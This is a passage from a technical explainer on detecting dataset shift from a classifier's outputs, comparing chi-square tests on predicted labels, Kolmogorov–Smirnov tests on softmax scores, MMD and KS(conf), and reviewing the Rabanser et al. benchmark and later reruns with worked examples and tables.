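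Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt also tested their claim on 21 datasets of tabular records, with 1,000 cases per sample. They randomised up to half of the predictions and found that average power fell as the share of random predictions grew. Detecting subtle shifts, or shifts that affected only a few cases, required a better classifier. The experiment used the soft-score test, so it supports the general pattern but doesn't measure how much power the hard-label test loses.

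### Rare classes and small counts

The chi-square distribution only approximates the distribution of X², and the approximation becomes unreliable when expected counts are small. A common rule, due to the statistician Cochran, is that every expected count should be at least 5. Predicted classes often have lower expected counts than this. For example, a model that flags 0.1% of X-rays will flag about two in a reference set of 2,000 and about two in a window of the same size.

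Suppose the classifier flags one X-ray in the reference set and seven in the window. The expected count is four in each, X² is 4.5 and the chi-square p-value is 0.034, so the test raises an alarm at α = 0.05. Fisher's exact test avoids the chi-square approximation. It takes the eight flags as given and calculates how often a random division of the 4,000 X-rays into two equal groups would split them at least as unevenly. That probability is 0.07, so Fisher's test raises no alarm. The rule of 5 is cautious, however. If the true flag rate is 0.1% in both samples, the chi-square test gives a false alarm about 4% of the time, within the 5% limit.

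Low power is the bigger problem with rare classes, and an exact test doesn't fix it. Under the sample-size formula, detecting a doubling of the flag rate from 0.1% to 0.2% with 80% power requires about 23,500 X-rays in each sample.

For a table with many classes, a tester can avoid the chi-square approximation with a permutation test. The tester pools the predictions from both samples, divides them at random into two groups of the original sizes, and recalculates X². After thousands of repetitions, the p-value is the share of results at least as large as the original X². If the classifier never predicts a class in either sample, that class has expected counts of zero, and the formula would divide by zero. The tester then has to drop that class's column and subtract one degree of freedom.

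Another remedy is to merge rare classes into one before testing, which raises the expected counts and lowers the degrees of freedom. Lipton and colleagues suggest merging because it can also make a non-invertible confusion matrix invertible. But the test can then no longer detect cases moving between the classes that were merged. The clinic should also choose the groups using only the reference set. If it tries several groupings on the new data and keeps the one with the lowest p-value, the false-alarm rate will exceed α.

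### What predicted labels leave out

The hard-label test uses only the predicted labels, so it can detect a change in scores only when some of them cross the boundary between classes. If a new scanner produces blurrier images and the scores of patients with pneumonia fall from around 0.95 to around 0.60, the table of counts stays the same. But if many scores move from 0.49 to 0.51, the test may raise an alarm even though the scores barely changed.

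This can make a large difference. When Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt added a little noise to their tabular data, the hard-label test detected the noise 4% of the time and the soft-score test detected it 74% of the time.

Geneticists have met the same problem. People differ in how many copies they carry of some stretches of DNA, and laboratories infer the number from a continuous signal. Researchers usually assign each person to a category and then compare patients with healthy people using a chi-square test. Kim, Gordon and colleagues (2008), in *Computing Power and Sample Size for Case-Control Association Studies*, compared this approach with a likelihood-ratio test on the signal itself. The likelihood-ratio test had more power in the situations they considered, especially when the categories that raised the risk of disease were rare. It requires a model of how the signal varies within each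 category, and they used normal distributions with equal variance. Softmax scores often pile up near 0 and 1, so a test on them needs to work without that assumption.

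## How does the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on softmax scores work?

For a classifier with K classes, the soft-score test of Rabanser and colleagues, BBSDs, works as follows:

1. Run the classifier on the reference set and the deployment window, and keep all K softmax scores for every case.
2. Take one class and build the empirical cumulative distribution of its scores in each sample. For any score z, F(z) is the share of reference cases that score z or lower, and G(z) is the same share in the window.
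3. Find the largest vertical gap between the two curves, D = max |F(z) − G(z)|.
4. Convert D into a p-value, and repeat steps 2 to 4 for the other classes.
5. Report a shift if the smallest of the K p-values is below α/K.

### From a gap to a p-value

Suppose five reference X-rays have pneumonia scores of 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.30 and 0.80, and five recent ones have scores of 0.04, 0.40, 0.60, 0.70 and 0.90. The curves change only at these ten values, so D must occur at one of them. Here are some of the gaps:

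| Score z | Reference share F(z) | Window share G(z) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.10 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.40 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 |

The largest gap is 0.6, at a score of 0.30. Viehmann (2021), in *Numerically more stable computation of the p-values for the two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test*, explains how to get an exact p-value by counting. If nothing has changed, the reference scores are equally likely to occupy any five of the ten places in the sorted list. There are 252 ways to choose five places, and 90 of them give a gap of at least 0.6, so the p-value is 90/252, or 0.36. With only five cases on each side, even a gap of 0.6 is weak evidence of a shift.

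With n reference cases and m recent ones, the p-value in large samples is close to 2 exp(−2D²nm/(n + m)). Setting this equal to α and solving for D gives the critical gap, the smallest gap that raises an alarm:

critical gap = √(−ln(α/2)/2) · √((n + m)/(nm)).

Wei and Dudley (2011), in *Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz Inequalities for the Two-sample Case*, proved that this approximation never understates the p-value when the two samples are the same size and have at least 458 cases each, so the false-alarm rate of a single test stays at or below α. They have no general proof for unequal samples, but they checked every pair of sizes up to 200 by computer and found only three exceptions, all with at most three cases per sample.

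With 1,000 cases on each side and α = 0.05, the critical gap for one test is about 0.061.

### What does the correction for K tests cost?

Ten independent tests at α = 0.05 would give at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. The Bonferroni correction uses a cut-off of α/K for each of K tests. This keeps the combined false-alarm rate at or below α, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances.

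This argument works however the tests are related, which is why Rabanser and colleagues chose the correction. Softmax scores add up to 1, so the K tests can't be independent. How strongly they are related depends on the classifier and the data, and testers don't usually know this beforehand.

Replacing α with α/K in the formula turns −ln(α/2) into ln K + ln(2/α). The critical gap therefore grows only with the square root of the logarithm of K. The table gives the gap for 1,000 cases in each sample at α = 0.05, and the number of cases that would bring it back to 0.061:

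| Classes K | Cut-off for each p-value | Critical gap | Cases per sample for a gap of 0.061 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One test, no correction | 0.05 | 0.061 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.066 | 1,188 |
| 10 | 0.005 | 0.077 | 1,624 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 0.091 | 2,248 |
| 1,000 | 0.00005 | 0.103 | 2,873 |

Increasing the number of classes from 10 to 1,000 makes the cut-off for each p-value a hundred times stricter but raises the critical gap by only a third.

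If the tests are independent, the correction keeps the combined false-alarm rate close to the intended 5%. Ten independent tests at 0.005, for example, have a combined rate of 4.9%. The rate falls further below 5% when the tests overlap, and with two classes they overlap completely. The score for "no pneumonia" is 1 minus the score for "pneumonia", so its two curves are mirror images of the pneumonia curves and have the same largest gap. Both tests give the same p-value, and the correction needlessly compares it with α/2. Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt point out that the real false-alarm rate is then at most α/2 and that the test loses power. Testing only one of the two scores, at the full α, avoids this loss. According to the table, it helps about as much as adding 19% more cases.

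Holm's method can identify more classes than Bonferroni's as having changed scores, but it never raises an alarm that Bonferroni's would not. Both methods compare the smallest p-value with α/K, and Holm's rejects no hypotheses if that p-value is larger.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which controls the false-discovery rate, can detect a shift even when no single p-value is small enough to pass the Bonferroni correction. It sorts the K p-values and compares the smallest with α/K, the next with 2α/K, and so on up to α for the largest. It reports a shift if any p-value is below its threshold. With α = 0.05, ten p-values of 0.04 would lead it to report a shift because the largest is below 0.05, whereas Bonferroni would require one below 0.005. Alibi Detect, a software library whose test is described in Seldon's *Kolmogorov-Smirnov*, lets users choose either correction.

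The procedure's guarantee depends on how the p-values are related. *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) explains that the guarantee holds under a form of positive dependence, but that under arbitrary dependence the error rate can rise by a factor of about log K for K classes, which is 2.3 for 10 classes and 6.9 for 1,000. Softmax scores tend to move in opposite directions, but their p-values may not. With two classes, for example, the scores are perfectly opposed and the p-values are identical. Bonferroni seems the safer default unless the tester has measured the false-alarm rate on reference data.

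### What does the test gain and lose by using ranks?

The p-value depends only on the order of the pooled scores, so it would not change if we took the logarithm of every pneumonia score or applied any other transformation that preserves the order.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test suits softmax scores, which often cluster near 0 and 1. Suppose half of the reference X-rays have a pneumonia score below 0.001. A new scanner raises the scores very slightly, so only 40% of recent X-rays are below 0.001. The gap at that point is 0.10, well above the critical gap of 0.066 for two classes and 1,000 cases per sample. The test will probably raise an alarm, even though no predicted label has changed and the average score has barely moved.

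The test is much worse at detecting a large change in a few cases. If a shift replaces 5% of the cases and leaves the rest unchanged, no cumulative share can move by more than 0.05, however extreme the new scores are. In the outbreak that raises pneumonia from 10% to 15% of patients, even a perfect classifier produces a true gap of only 0.05, so with 1,000 X-rays per sample the observed gap reaches the 0.066 threshold only when chance adds to it. The test's power is about 40% by a large-sample calculation, compared with 92% for the hard-label test with the same classifier.

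The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test applies the same critical gap at every score. By chance, a cumulative share varies most when it is near 50% and much less when it is near 0% or 100%. The critical gap has to be large enough to allow for chance variation in the middle of the distribution, so it is needlessly large at the ends, where a small group of sick patients changes the curve. The chi-square test on two predicted labels compares the samples at a single point and uses the sampling error at that point, so a difference of about 0.03 is enough to be significant.

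The same limit applies with many classes. If one of 1,000 equally common classes disappears, the shift affects 0.1% of cases, so no score's distribution can move by more than 0.001. The critical gap of 0.103 is about a hundred times larger. The soft-score test can therefore be nearly useless for detecting a change in a single class among many, even though the Bonferroni correction grows slowly.

### Ties and tiny samples

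The standard p-values assume that no two scores are equal, but real scores may tie. Software may round them, very confident networks may output exactly 1, and a random forest (a classifier that averages many decision trees) with 100 trees may produce only 101 different scores. *Detecting changes in maps of gamma spectra with Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests* (2015) describes the same problem with a radiation detector that sorts energies into bins. Ties make the p-values too large, so the test raises fewer alarms than it should. A permutation test avoids this because it keeps the ties when it shuffles the scores.

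Ties may explain a result of Maggio and Dreyfus-Schmidt, who used random forests. On their two-class datasets, the p-value cut-off that gave 5% false alarms in random splits of the reference data averaged 0.089, compared with Bonferroni's 0.025. The duplicate test explains an increase only to 0.05. On three datasets where the smaller class made up less than 1% of cases, the p-values without a shift were mostly close to 1. A forest may well have given most cases in those datasets a score of exactly 0 for the smaller class.

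The p-values are also coarse in tiny samples. When both samples contain n cases, D can only be a multiple of 1/n. *Some notes on biasedness and unbiasedness of two-sample Kolmogorov-Smirnov test* (2011) points out that there are just 50 possible results with 50 cases each. With ten cases each, a gap of 0.7 has an exact p-value of 0.012 and a gap of 0.8 has one of 0.002, and no p-value in between is possible. Testing a ten-class classifier requires a p-value below 0.005, so the gap must be at least 0.8. The combined false-alarm rate is then at most 2.1%, less than half the rate the tester allowed.

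The large-sample formula is also unreliable for small samples. In the example with five X-rays on each side, complete separation of the two samples has an exact p-value of 0.008, but the formula gives 0.013. Viehmann quotes a 1957 warning that the formula was "highly inaccurate" for samples of 12 to 18 cases. Exact calculation was laborious then, but computers can now do it for much larger samples, so there is little reason to use the formula for small ones.

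### Testing the whole score vector

A tester can avoid the correction for K tests by comparing the score vectors as a whole. The usual method is maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which measures whether cases from the same sample resemble each other more than cases from different samples do. It needs a kernel, a function that gives the similarity of two vectors. Rabanser and colleagues used

κ(x, x′) = exp(−‖x − x′‖²/σ),

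which is 1 for identical vectors and approaches 0 as they move apart. They set σ to the median distance between the pooled vectors. The squared MMD is then

MMD² = (average κ within the reference set) + (average κ within the window) − 2 × (average κ between the two).

The averages within each sample leave out comparisons of a case with itself. The kernel maps each vector to a point in a high-dimensional space, and MMD is the distance between the average points of the two distributions. With this kernel, the distance is zero only if the distributions are identical, so MMD can in principle detect changes in how the scores vary together, which the separate tests can miss. The p-value comes from a permutation test.

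MMD compares every case with every other, which means about two million pairs when each sample has 1,000 cases. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used at most 1,000 cases per sample when they applied it to simulated shifts in MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. At that size, MMD on the softmax vectors detected 50% of the shifts, and separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the same scores detected 70%. With 100 cases, the figures were 35% and 47%. The researchers were surprised that the separate tests performed so well despite the heavy correction for multiple testing.

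A likely reason is that MMD depends on distances, not ranks. If a score moves from 0.9990 to 0.9995, its kernel similarity to other scores hardly changes, but it may pass hundreds of them in the ranking. The experiment used only one kernel with one rule for σ, so a kernel more sensitive to small distances might do better.

### Testing only the top score

Another way to avoid the correction is to test only one number per case. Sun and Lampert (2018), in *KS(conf)*, proposed using the confidence, the largest softmax score. They argued that the full vector has too many dimensions to model well, and that most deployed systems already report the confidence. With 1,000 classes and 1,000 cases in each sample, testing one number instead of 1,000 lowers the critical gap from 0.103 to 0.061.

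First, the tester runs the classifier on n validation images, sorts the confidences and builds their cumulative distribution F, with straight lines between the observed values. For each later batch of m images, the tester replaces every confidence Z with F(Z), which is roughly its rank among the validation images. If nothing has changed, these values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test statistic is the largest gap between their cumulative distribution and a straight diagonal line. At significance level α, the test raises an alarm when this gap exceeds about √(−ln(α/2)/(2m)).

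This threshold contains no n, because the method treats the validation distribution as exact. That is reasonable if the validation set is much larger than the batch. If the two are the same size, a test at α = 0.05 would raise false alarms nearly a third of the time, and the tester should use the two-sample formula instead.

The journal version, Sun and Lampert's *KS(conf)* (2019), tested the method on five image networks, from the small MobileNet25 to the large NASNetAlarge. All five had learned to sort photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. The researchers calibrated on 50,000 validation images and used 100,000 test images to measure false alarms. They simulated three kinds of shift:

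- photographs of ten animal classes that were not among the 1,000, both mixed together and one class at a time
- frames from videos, which have motion blur and other differences from still photographs
- batches made of copies of a single image, as if a camera had frozen

With batches of 1,000 images and α = 0.01, KS(conf) had an average detection rate of 100% in all of these settings. It needed between 50 and 1,000 images for the single animal classes and about 30 for frozen images. Its false-alarm rate stayed close to or below the chosen significance level.

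Raising an alarm when the average confidence falls too low is simpler, but it did much worse. It never detected four of the ten animal classes, including bobcats, for which the networks were more confident than on ordinary images. A version that also raised an alarm when the average was too high detected bobcats every time but detected blue whales in only 43% of batches. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test doesn't have this weakness because it compares the whole distribution, including its spread.

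The researchers also tried a chi-square test on the predicted labels, but it gave far too many false alarms. They attribute this to small expected counts, since even their largest batches averaged only one image per class. They dropped the test before measuring power, and they didn't include separate tests for each class. Their results therefore show that KS(conf) beats tests on the average confidence, but they don't show whether it beats BBSDh or BBSDs.

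KS(conf) may not detect label shift, because confidence doesn't show which class the classifier predicted. An X-ray with a score of 0.93 for pneumonia counts the same as one with 0.93 for no pneumonia. If the classifier is equally confident about sick and healthy patients, an outbreak leaves the distribution of confidences unchanged, and KS(conf) can't detect it with any number of cases.

In further experiments, Sun and Lampert imitated camera faults and recorded the smallest batch that raised an alarm in all 10,000 repetitions. For upside-down images, the batch had to contain 100 to 300 images, depending on the network. For swapped red and blue channels, it had to contain 300 to 3,000. The mildest sensor noise went undetected even in batches of 10,000 images.

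More damage didn't always make detection easier. With 60% of the pixels turned black or white, the test needed a batch of 30 images to detect the shift using NASNetAlarge, but at 80% it needed 1,000, because the network's confidence had returned to nearly normal. When every pixel was random, NASNetAlarge was more confident on average than on real photographs and labelled all the images "window screen". The networks tested date from 2018 or earlier and differed greatly from one another, so these batch sizes are a poor guide to what a newer classifier would need.

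## How well did it do in the first large comparison, and why?

The earliest evidence for black-box shift detection came from a small experiment on MNIST in 2018. Lipton and colleagues split 60,000 handwritten digits into three sets of 20,000: one to train a small neural network, one as the reference set and one as the deployment window. They removed varying fractions of the fives from the first two sets, so that fives were more common in the window. When they removed none, the p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should without a shift. When they removed half, fives fell from about 9% of the reference set to 5%, and the test on the network's outputs had more power than a kernel test on the raw pixels and nearly as much as a test on the true labels.

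This setting suited the method because the only change was a label shift. Rabanser and colleagues then ran a much larger comparison, with more methods and shifts that the theory doesn't cover. They posted it in October 2018 and presented it at NeurIPS in December 2019. With 1,000 images, the soft-score test came first and detected 70% of the shifts, but its lead depended heavily on which shifts the researchers chose.

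### What the comparison covered

The researchers used MNIST, whose images have 784 pixel values each, and CIFAR-10, whose photographs have 3,072. Both collections have ten classes. The classifier was a ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer image-recognition network. The researchers set aside 10,000 images from each collection as reference cases and another 10,000 for deployment windows of 10 to 10,000 images.

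Each method turns an image into a list of numbers, called a representation, and then tests whether the two samples differ. The comparison included these representations:

- the raw pixels
- 32 numbers from principal components analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which the training images vary most
- 32 numbers from a random projection, in which each number is a randomly weighted sum of pixels
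- 32 numbers from an autoencoder, a network that learns to compress images and then reconstruct them
- 32 numbers from an untrained autoencoder, which still has its initial random weights
- the classifier's ten softmax scores
- the classifier's predicted label
- the output of a domain classifier, a second ResNet-18 that learns to tell reference images from deployment images

The researchers used the chi-square test for the predicted labels. They trained the domain classifier on half of the images and used a binomial test to check whether its accuracy on the other half differed from 50%. They tested every other representation with separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests, using the Bonferroni correction, and also with a single MMD test, which they ran on no more than 1,000 images.

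They simulated ten shifts by altering the deployment images:

- weak, medium or strong random noise, with a standard deviation of 1, 10 or 100
- weak, medium or strong image changes, which combine rotation, sideways movement and zoom (the rotation settings were 10, 40 and 90 degrees)
- adversarial images, which have small pixel changes calculated to make a classifier go wrong
- missing zeros, where they deleted some of the images in class 0 (the digit zero in MNIST)
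- missing zeros combined with medium image changes
- only zeros, where they deleted every other class and also made medium image changes

Each shift affected 10%, 50% or 100% of the relevant images. The researchers tested every setting at α = 0.05 on five random splits between reference and deployment images. Random splits were a sensible precaution because MNIST's official test set differs from its training set. With two collections, three percentages and five splits, each shift had 30 runs, so each method's overall detection rate is an average over 300 runs across all ten shifts.

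### Which method detected the most shifts?

The table gives the share of runs in which each method reported a shift, for windows of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 images. KS stands for the separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests.

| Representation | KS, 100 | KS, 1,000 | KS, 10,000 | MMD, 100 | MMD, 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 72% | 28% | 55% |
| PCA | 36% | 54% | 63% | 38% | 55% |
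| Random projection | 27% | 55% | 68% | 31% | 54% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 55% | 69% | 38% | 59% |
| Untrained autoencoder | 33% | 56% | 77% | 43% | 61% |
| Softmax scores | 47% | 70% | 79% | 35% | 50% |

The hard-label test detected 22%, 46% and 57% of the shifts at the three window sizes, and the domain classifier detected 21%, 51% and 67%.

The soft-score test, which combines softmax scores with KS, had the highest detection rate among the KS tests at every window size. At 1,000 images, it was nine percentage points ahead of the best MMD test. With 500 images, it detected 65% of the shifts, more than the hard-label test did with 10,000.

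None of the methods did well on very small windows. With ten images, the soft-score test detected 19% of the shifts, and the best MMD test detected 20%.

### Which shifts were hard?

In an appendix, the researchers plot the methods' results for each shift. They tabulated detection rates by shift only for the soft-score test and for MMD on the untrained autoencoder, its closest rival:

| Shift | Soft-score, 100 | Soft-score, 1,000 | Soft-score, 10,000 | MMD, 1,000 |
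|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak noise | 3% | 10% | 10% | 7% |
| Medium noise | 13% | 23% | 37% | 30% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Weak image changes | 30% | 70% | 93% | 63% |
| Medium image changes | 67% | 90% | 100% | 70% |
| Strong image changes | 70% | 97% | 100% | 87% |
| Adversarial images | 43% | 83% | 90% | 40% |
| Missing zeros | 7% | 40% | 70% | 30% |
| Missing zeros and medium image changes | 93% | 100% | 100% | 87% |
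| Only zeros and medium image changes | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Weak noise was practically undetectable. The test detected it in three of 30 runs (10%), and with a false-alarm rate of 5%, it would be expected to report a shift in one or two of 30 runs without any noise. Increasing the window from 500 to 10,000 images made no difference.

More surprisingly, the soft-score test detected the missing zeros in only 40% of runs with 1,000 images. This is the only pure label shift among the ten, and Lipton and colleagues designed the method for label shift.

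The sizes of the shifts explain most of this. Zeros normally make up about 10% of the images. Deleting a tenth of them lowers that share to 9.1%, deleting half lowers it to 5.3%, and deleting all lowers it to 0%. Even with a perfect classifier, the largest true gaps between the score distributions are therefore about 0.009, 0.047 and 0.10. With 1,000 images in each sample, the critical gap for ten classes is 0.077, or 0.057 if the test uses all 10,000 reference images. So the test should nearly always detect the loss of all the zeros, sometimes detect the loss of half and almost never detect the loss of a tenth, which gives a predicted detection rate a little above one third. With 10,000 images in each sample, the critical gap falls to about 0.024, so the test should also detect the loss of half the zeros, and the predicted rate rises to two thirds. The observed rates were 40% and 70%.

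The hard-label test should do better on this shift. The formula for λ gives the chi-square test on a perfect classifier's labels a power of about 80% when half the zeros are missing and each sample has 1,000 images. The researchers' tables don't give the hard-label test's detection rate for each shift, so this is a prediction, but it is a good reason not to treat the overall 70% and 46% as a ranking for label shift.

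Detection also depended on what share of the images the shift affected. With 1,000 images, the soft-score test detected 54% of shifts at the 10% setting, 72% at 50% and 84% at 100%. The 54% overstates how well the test detects shifts that affect few images, because it includes two combined shifts in which the percentage applies to only one of the changes and the other affects at least half of the images at every setting. The test detected both combined shifts in every run, and without them its rate at the 10% setting falls to about 43%. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that outlier detection may work better when a shift affects only a small share of the images.

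### Do fewer dimensions explain the result?

An obvious explanation is that ten softmax scores are easier to test than thousands of pixels. Lipton et al. and Rabanser et al. both motivate their methods partly by the weakness of two-sample tests in high dimensions, citing the same paper.

That paper is by Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues (2014), in *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests*. They point out that a simulation can make a test look good or bad in high dimensions, depending on how the difference between the two distributions grows as dimensions are added. For a fair comparison, they hold the Kullback–Leibler divergence constant. This is a standard measure of how distinguishable two distributions are. One of their examples is a pair of bell-shaped distributions in d dimensions, which have the same spread s in every direction and whose means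 differ by an amount Δ in one coordinate only. If the kernel's width is the median distance between points, then

MMD² ≈ Δ² / (e s² (d + 2)),

where e is about 2.718. Going from 10 dimensions to 1,000 makes this about 84 times smaller, although the two distributions are exactly as distinguishable as before. The error in estimating MMD² doesn't shrink in the same way, so the difference gets lost in the noise.

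Reddi and colleagues found that power falls polynomially as dimension grows, so Lipton and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as showing that testing becomes exponentially harder. In Reddi and colleagues' calculations, MMD itself shrinks exponentially only when the kernel's width doesn't suit the data.

The benchmark gives little support to this explanation. Reducing 3,072 pixel values to 32 with PCA or a random projection barely changed the detection rate at 1,000 images for either KS or MMD. The predicted label and the domain classifier's output are single numbers, and both did worse than raw pixels.

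The smaller correction for multiple testing doesn't explain much of the softmax scores' 14-point lead either. Testing ten numbers instead of 32 lowers the critical gap from 0.085 to 0.077, which helps about as much as 19% more images. For KS on the untrained autoencoder, doubling the window from 500 to 1,000 images raised the detection rate by seven points. At that rate, 19% more images would add about two points.

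Most of these shifts change many pixels at once, which is probably why the curse of dimensionality didn't show up more clearly. Reddi and colleagues put the whole difference in one coordinate, so every further dimension adds only noise. When an image is rotated or noisy, further pixels also carry evidence of the change. Reddi and colleagues note that if the means differ in every coordinate, the problem becomes easier as dimensions are added. In an earlier simulation of that kind, power fell only slowly.

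### Did it help that the classifier had learned from labels?

With KS and 1,000 images, the classifier's softmax scores detected 70% of shifts. The four 32-number representations made without labels each detected between 54% and 56%, whether they came from PCA, random weights or a network trained to reconstruct images. Learning from labels therefore seems to help detect shifts, while learning to compress images doesn't seem to.

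This is an inference, because the representations differed in other ways too. The autoencoder had three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, while the classifier was a ResNet-18. A cleaner experiment, which the benchmark did not include, would compare the trained classifier with the same network either before training or after training on a task without labels.

In theory, labels should help a test detect label shift, because the true class probabilities contain all the evidence about it. This argument covers only label shift, so it can't explain the benchmark result, in which the soft-score test got most of its high scores on altered images.

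A more likely reason is that training on labels makes the scores sensitive to the parts of an image that distinguish the classes. Rotating a photograph of a ship by 40 degrees changes those parts, and a classifier trained mostly on upright ships will make less confident predictions. An autoencoder's 32 numbers have to describe the whole image, so ordinary differences between photographs may make the effect of the same rotation hard to detect.

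### How much does a domain classifier lose by learning on the job?

The soft-score test uses a classifier that is already trained, so it can use every deployment image for the test itself. A domain classifier has to learn what has changed from some of the deployment images, and those images can't then be used to test it. With ten images from each sample, it trains on ten of the twenty and leaves ten for the binomial test, where it needs at least nine correct classifications for a significant result. It detected 1% of shifts at that size.

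Losing half of the images explains only part of the domain classifier's lower detection rate. With 1,000 images, it detected 51% of shifts, while the soft-score test detected 65% with 500. Even with 10,000 images, the domain classifier detected only 67%, compared with 70% for the soft-score test with 1,000. The rest of the gap is probably because the domain classifier has to learn useful features from a few hundred examples. It also loses information because the binomial test counts only whether each answer was right and ignores the classifier's confidence.

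The gap between the two methods shrank from 26 points at 100 images to 12 points at 10,000, as this explanation predicts. But it can't explain why the soft-score test beat PCA or the autoencoders, because none of these three methods learned from deployment images.

### Why did the scores need the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test?

The hard-label and soft-score tests use the same network, so the difference between 46% and 70% must come from the scores, the choice of test, or both. Scores have an advantage because they can change even when no predicted label does.

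But the scores alone are unlikely to explain the result, because with 1,000 images, MMD did worse on the softmax vectors than on any other representation.

A likely reason is that MMD depends on distances instead of ranks. A confident classifier gives almost all of its probability to one class, so two images with the same predicted class have nearly identical score vectors and a similarity close to 1. If their predicted classes differ, the distance between the vectors is about 1.41. With ten equally common classes, most pairs have different predicted classes, so 1.41 is also the median distance, and the kernel gives these pairs a similarity of about 0.24. The kernel value therefore depends mainly on whether two images have the same predicted label. If damaged images lower the network's confidence from 0.999 to 0.95, their similarity to ordinary images with the same predicted label is still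 about 0.997, so the drop hardly affects MMD. This would make MMD on softmax scores behave much like the hard-label test, and their detection rates with 1,000 images were close, at 50% and 46%.

For raw pixels, the kernel may have caused a different problem. Reddi and colleagues divide the squared distance between two points by the square of the median distance, so a typical pair has a similarity of about 0.37. The formula that Rabanser and colleagues printed divides by the median distance itself. If the typical distance between two images is 10, their similarity is then about 0.00005, and MMD depends almost entirely on the few pairs that are unusually close. Reddi and colleagues found that MMD shrinks exponentially with this kind of narrow kernel. If Rabanser and colleagues' software followed the printed formula, the benchmark may understate how well MMD can work on raw pixels. The formula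 makes little difference for the softmax vectors, which are only about 1.41 apart.

MMD can work very well on other representations. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) applied it to embeddings from the layer just before each classifier's output. Across four classifiers, three shifts and ten random seeds, MMD detected the shift in all 120 runs at the first opportunity, after 100 cases. This suggests that the shifts were easy for MMD to find, so the result doesn't show how well it would detect subtle ones. Still, embeddings keep information that softmax scores lose, and Rabanser and colleagues didn't include the classifier's embeddings in their comparison.

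### Did the choice of shifts favour the classifier?

Nearly half of the soft-score test's nine-point lead over the next-best method, MMD on the untrained autoencoder, came from adversarial images. With 1,000 images, the soft-score test detected this shift in 83% of runs, and MMD detected it in 40%. Each shift counts for a tenth of the overall average, so this 43-point difference adds 4.3 points to the lead.

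The researchers made these images with the fast gradient sign method, which works out whether brightening or darkening each pixel would increase a classifier's error, then moves every pixel a small step in that direction. The classifier's output changes a lot even though the pixels barely change, so a test on a classifier's output should do well here.

Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026) reran part of the benchmark in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* and reported the two image collections separately. On adversarial shifts in CIFAR-10, with 1,000 images, KS on raw pixels and KS on random projections detected none, and MMD on raw pixels detected 7%. The soft-score test averaged 83% over both collections, so even if it detected every adversarial shift on MNIST, it must have detected at least about two thirds of those on CIFAR-10.

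The results for random noise support the same explanation. Noise changes the pixels without targeting anything that the classifier uses, and MMD on the untrained autoencoder detected strong noise better than the soft-score test at every window size up to 1,000. With ten images, it detected the noise in 50% of runs, compared with 17% for the soft-score test.

The soft-score test has no clear advantage for missing zeros either. In the rerun by Pullu and colleagues, MMD on raw pixels detected this shift in 60% of runs on MNIST and 27% on CIFAR-10, an average of about 43%, compared with 40% for the soft-score test in the original benchmark. With so few runs, these figures are effectively equal.

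The soft-score test's lead over MMD on the untrained autoencoder comes from rotated, moved, enlarged and adversarial images, which are useful to detect because they are likely to make a classifier go wrong. On just the three noise shifts and the missing zeros, the two methods were nearly tied, at 40% for the soft-score test and 42% for MMD. A hospital that wants to know whether its patients have changed therefore can't assume that the same ranking applies.

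### How firm are the numbers?

Each figure for a single shift comes from 30 runs, with only five for each combination of image collection and percentage. The difference between 40% and 30% for missing zeros is therefore three runs. The researchers kept the training data fixed and varied only the split between reference and deployment images, so the five splits don't show how much the results would change with different training images. They also used only one kind of classifier.

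The averages cover collections on which the tests may perform very differently. In the rerun by Pullu and colleagues, all three tests detected every combined shift on MNIST but only about 60% on CIFAR-10. Both collections contain tiny images in ten balanced classes. The benchmark has no case comparable to a medical classifier, which might work with far larger images and a disease that affects one patient in a thousand.

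Rabanser and colleagues also ran the tests on a few shifts they hadn't simulated, including handwritten digits from another collection and photographs of objects from new angles (a shift that didn't hurt the classifier's performance). The averages don't include these runs.

The tables also don't show how often each method raised a false alarm in the cases without a shift, which the researchers included as a check. Detection rates mean little without that rate. Pullu and colleagues give an extreme example with the sliced Wasserstein distance, which compares two samples along many random directions. With a fixed alarm threshold, it raised false alarms between 50% and 100% of the time in 60 comparisons without any shift, depending on the sample size. The main methods in the original benchmark are safer because they use p-values. For the soft-score test, the Bonferroni correction probably keeps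 the false-alarm rate below the intended 5%, so excess false alarms are unlikely to explain its lead.

The conference's reviewers accepted the paper by Rabanser and colleagues despite a different objection. Their main argument against it was that it didn't compare the tests with any approach that isn't based on two-sample testing.

Pullu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Turkish online retailer Trendyol, reran the benchmark to check their own software before using it on shopping data. They used the same two collections, ten shifts, three percentages and five splits. For the three methods they compared with the published figures, the average error across window sizes was 3.0 to 5.3 percentage points. MMD on raw pixels with 1,000 images and KS on raw pixels with 10,000 both came within one point. The largest disagreements were for KS on random projections, where their detection rate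 was about 14 points lower than the original at both ten and 1,000 images. They attribute the gap at ten images to the coarse p-values of tiny samples, but cannot fully explain the gap at 1,000.

This is good evidence that the published figures for raw pixels are sound. But Pullu and colleagues did not rerun the domain classifier or the tests on softmax scores or predicted labels, so they did not check the soft-score test's 70% or its lead over the hard-label test.

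## Did later comparisons on tables, photographs and medical images agree?

Later comparisons only partly agreed with the 2018 benchmark. The soft-score test did best when class frequencies changed, and on photographs from ImageNet it beat the other standard two-sample tests. But when the patients, the scanners or how cases entered the data changed, tests on the inputs or on a network's internal features were usually better at detecting the shift.

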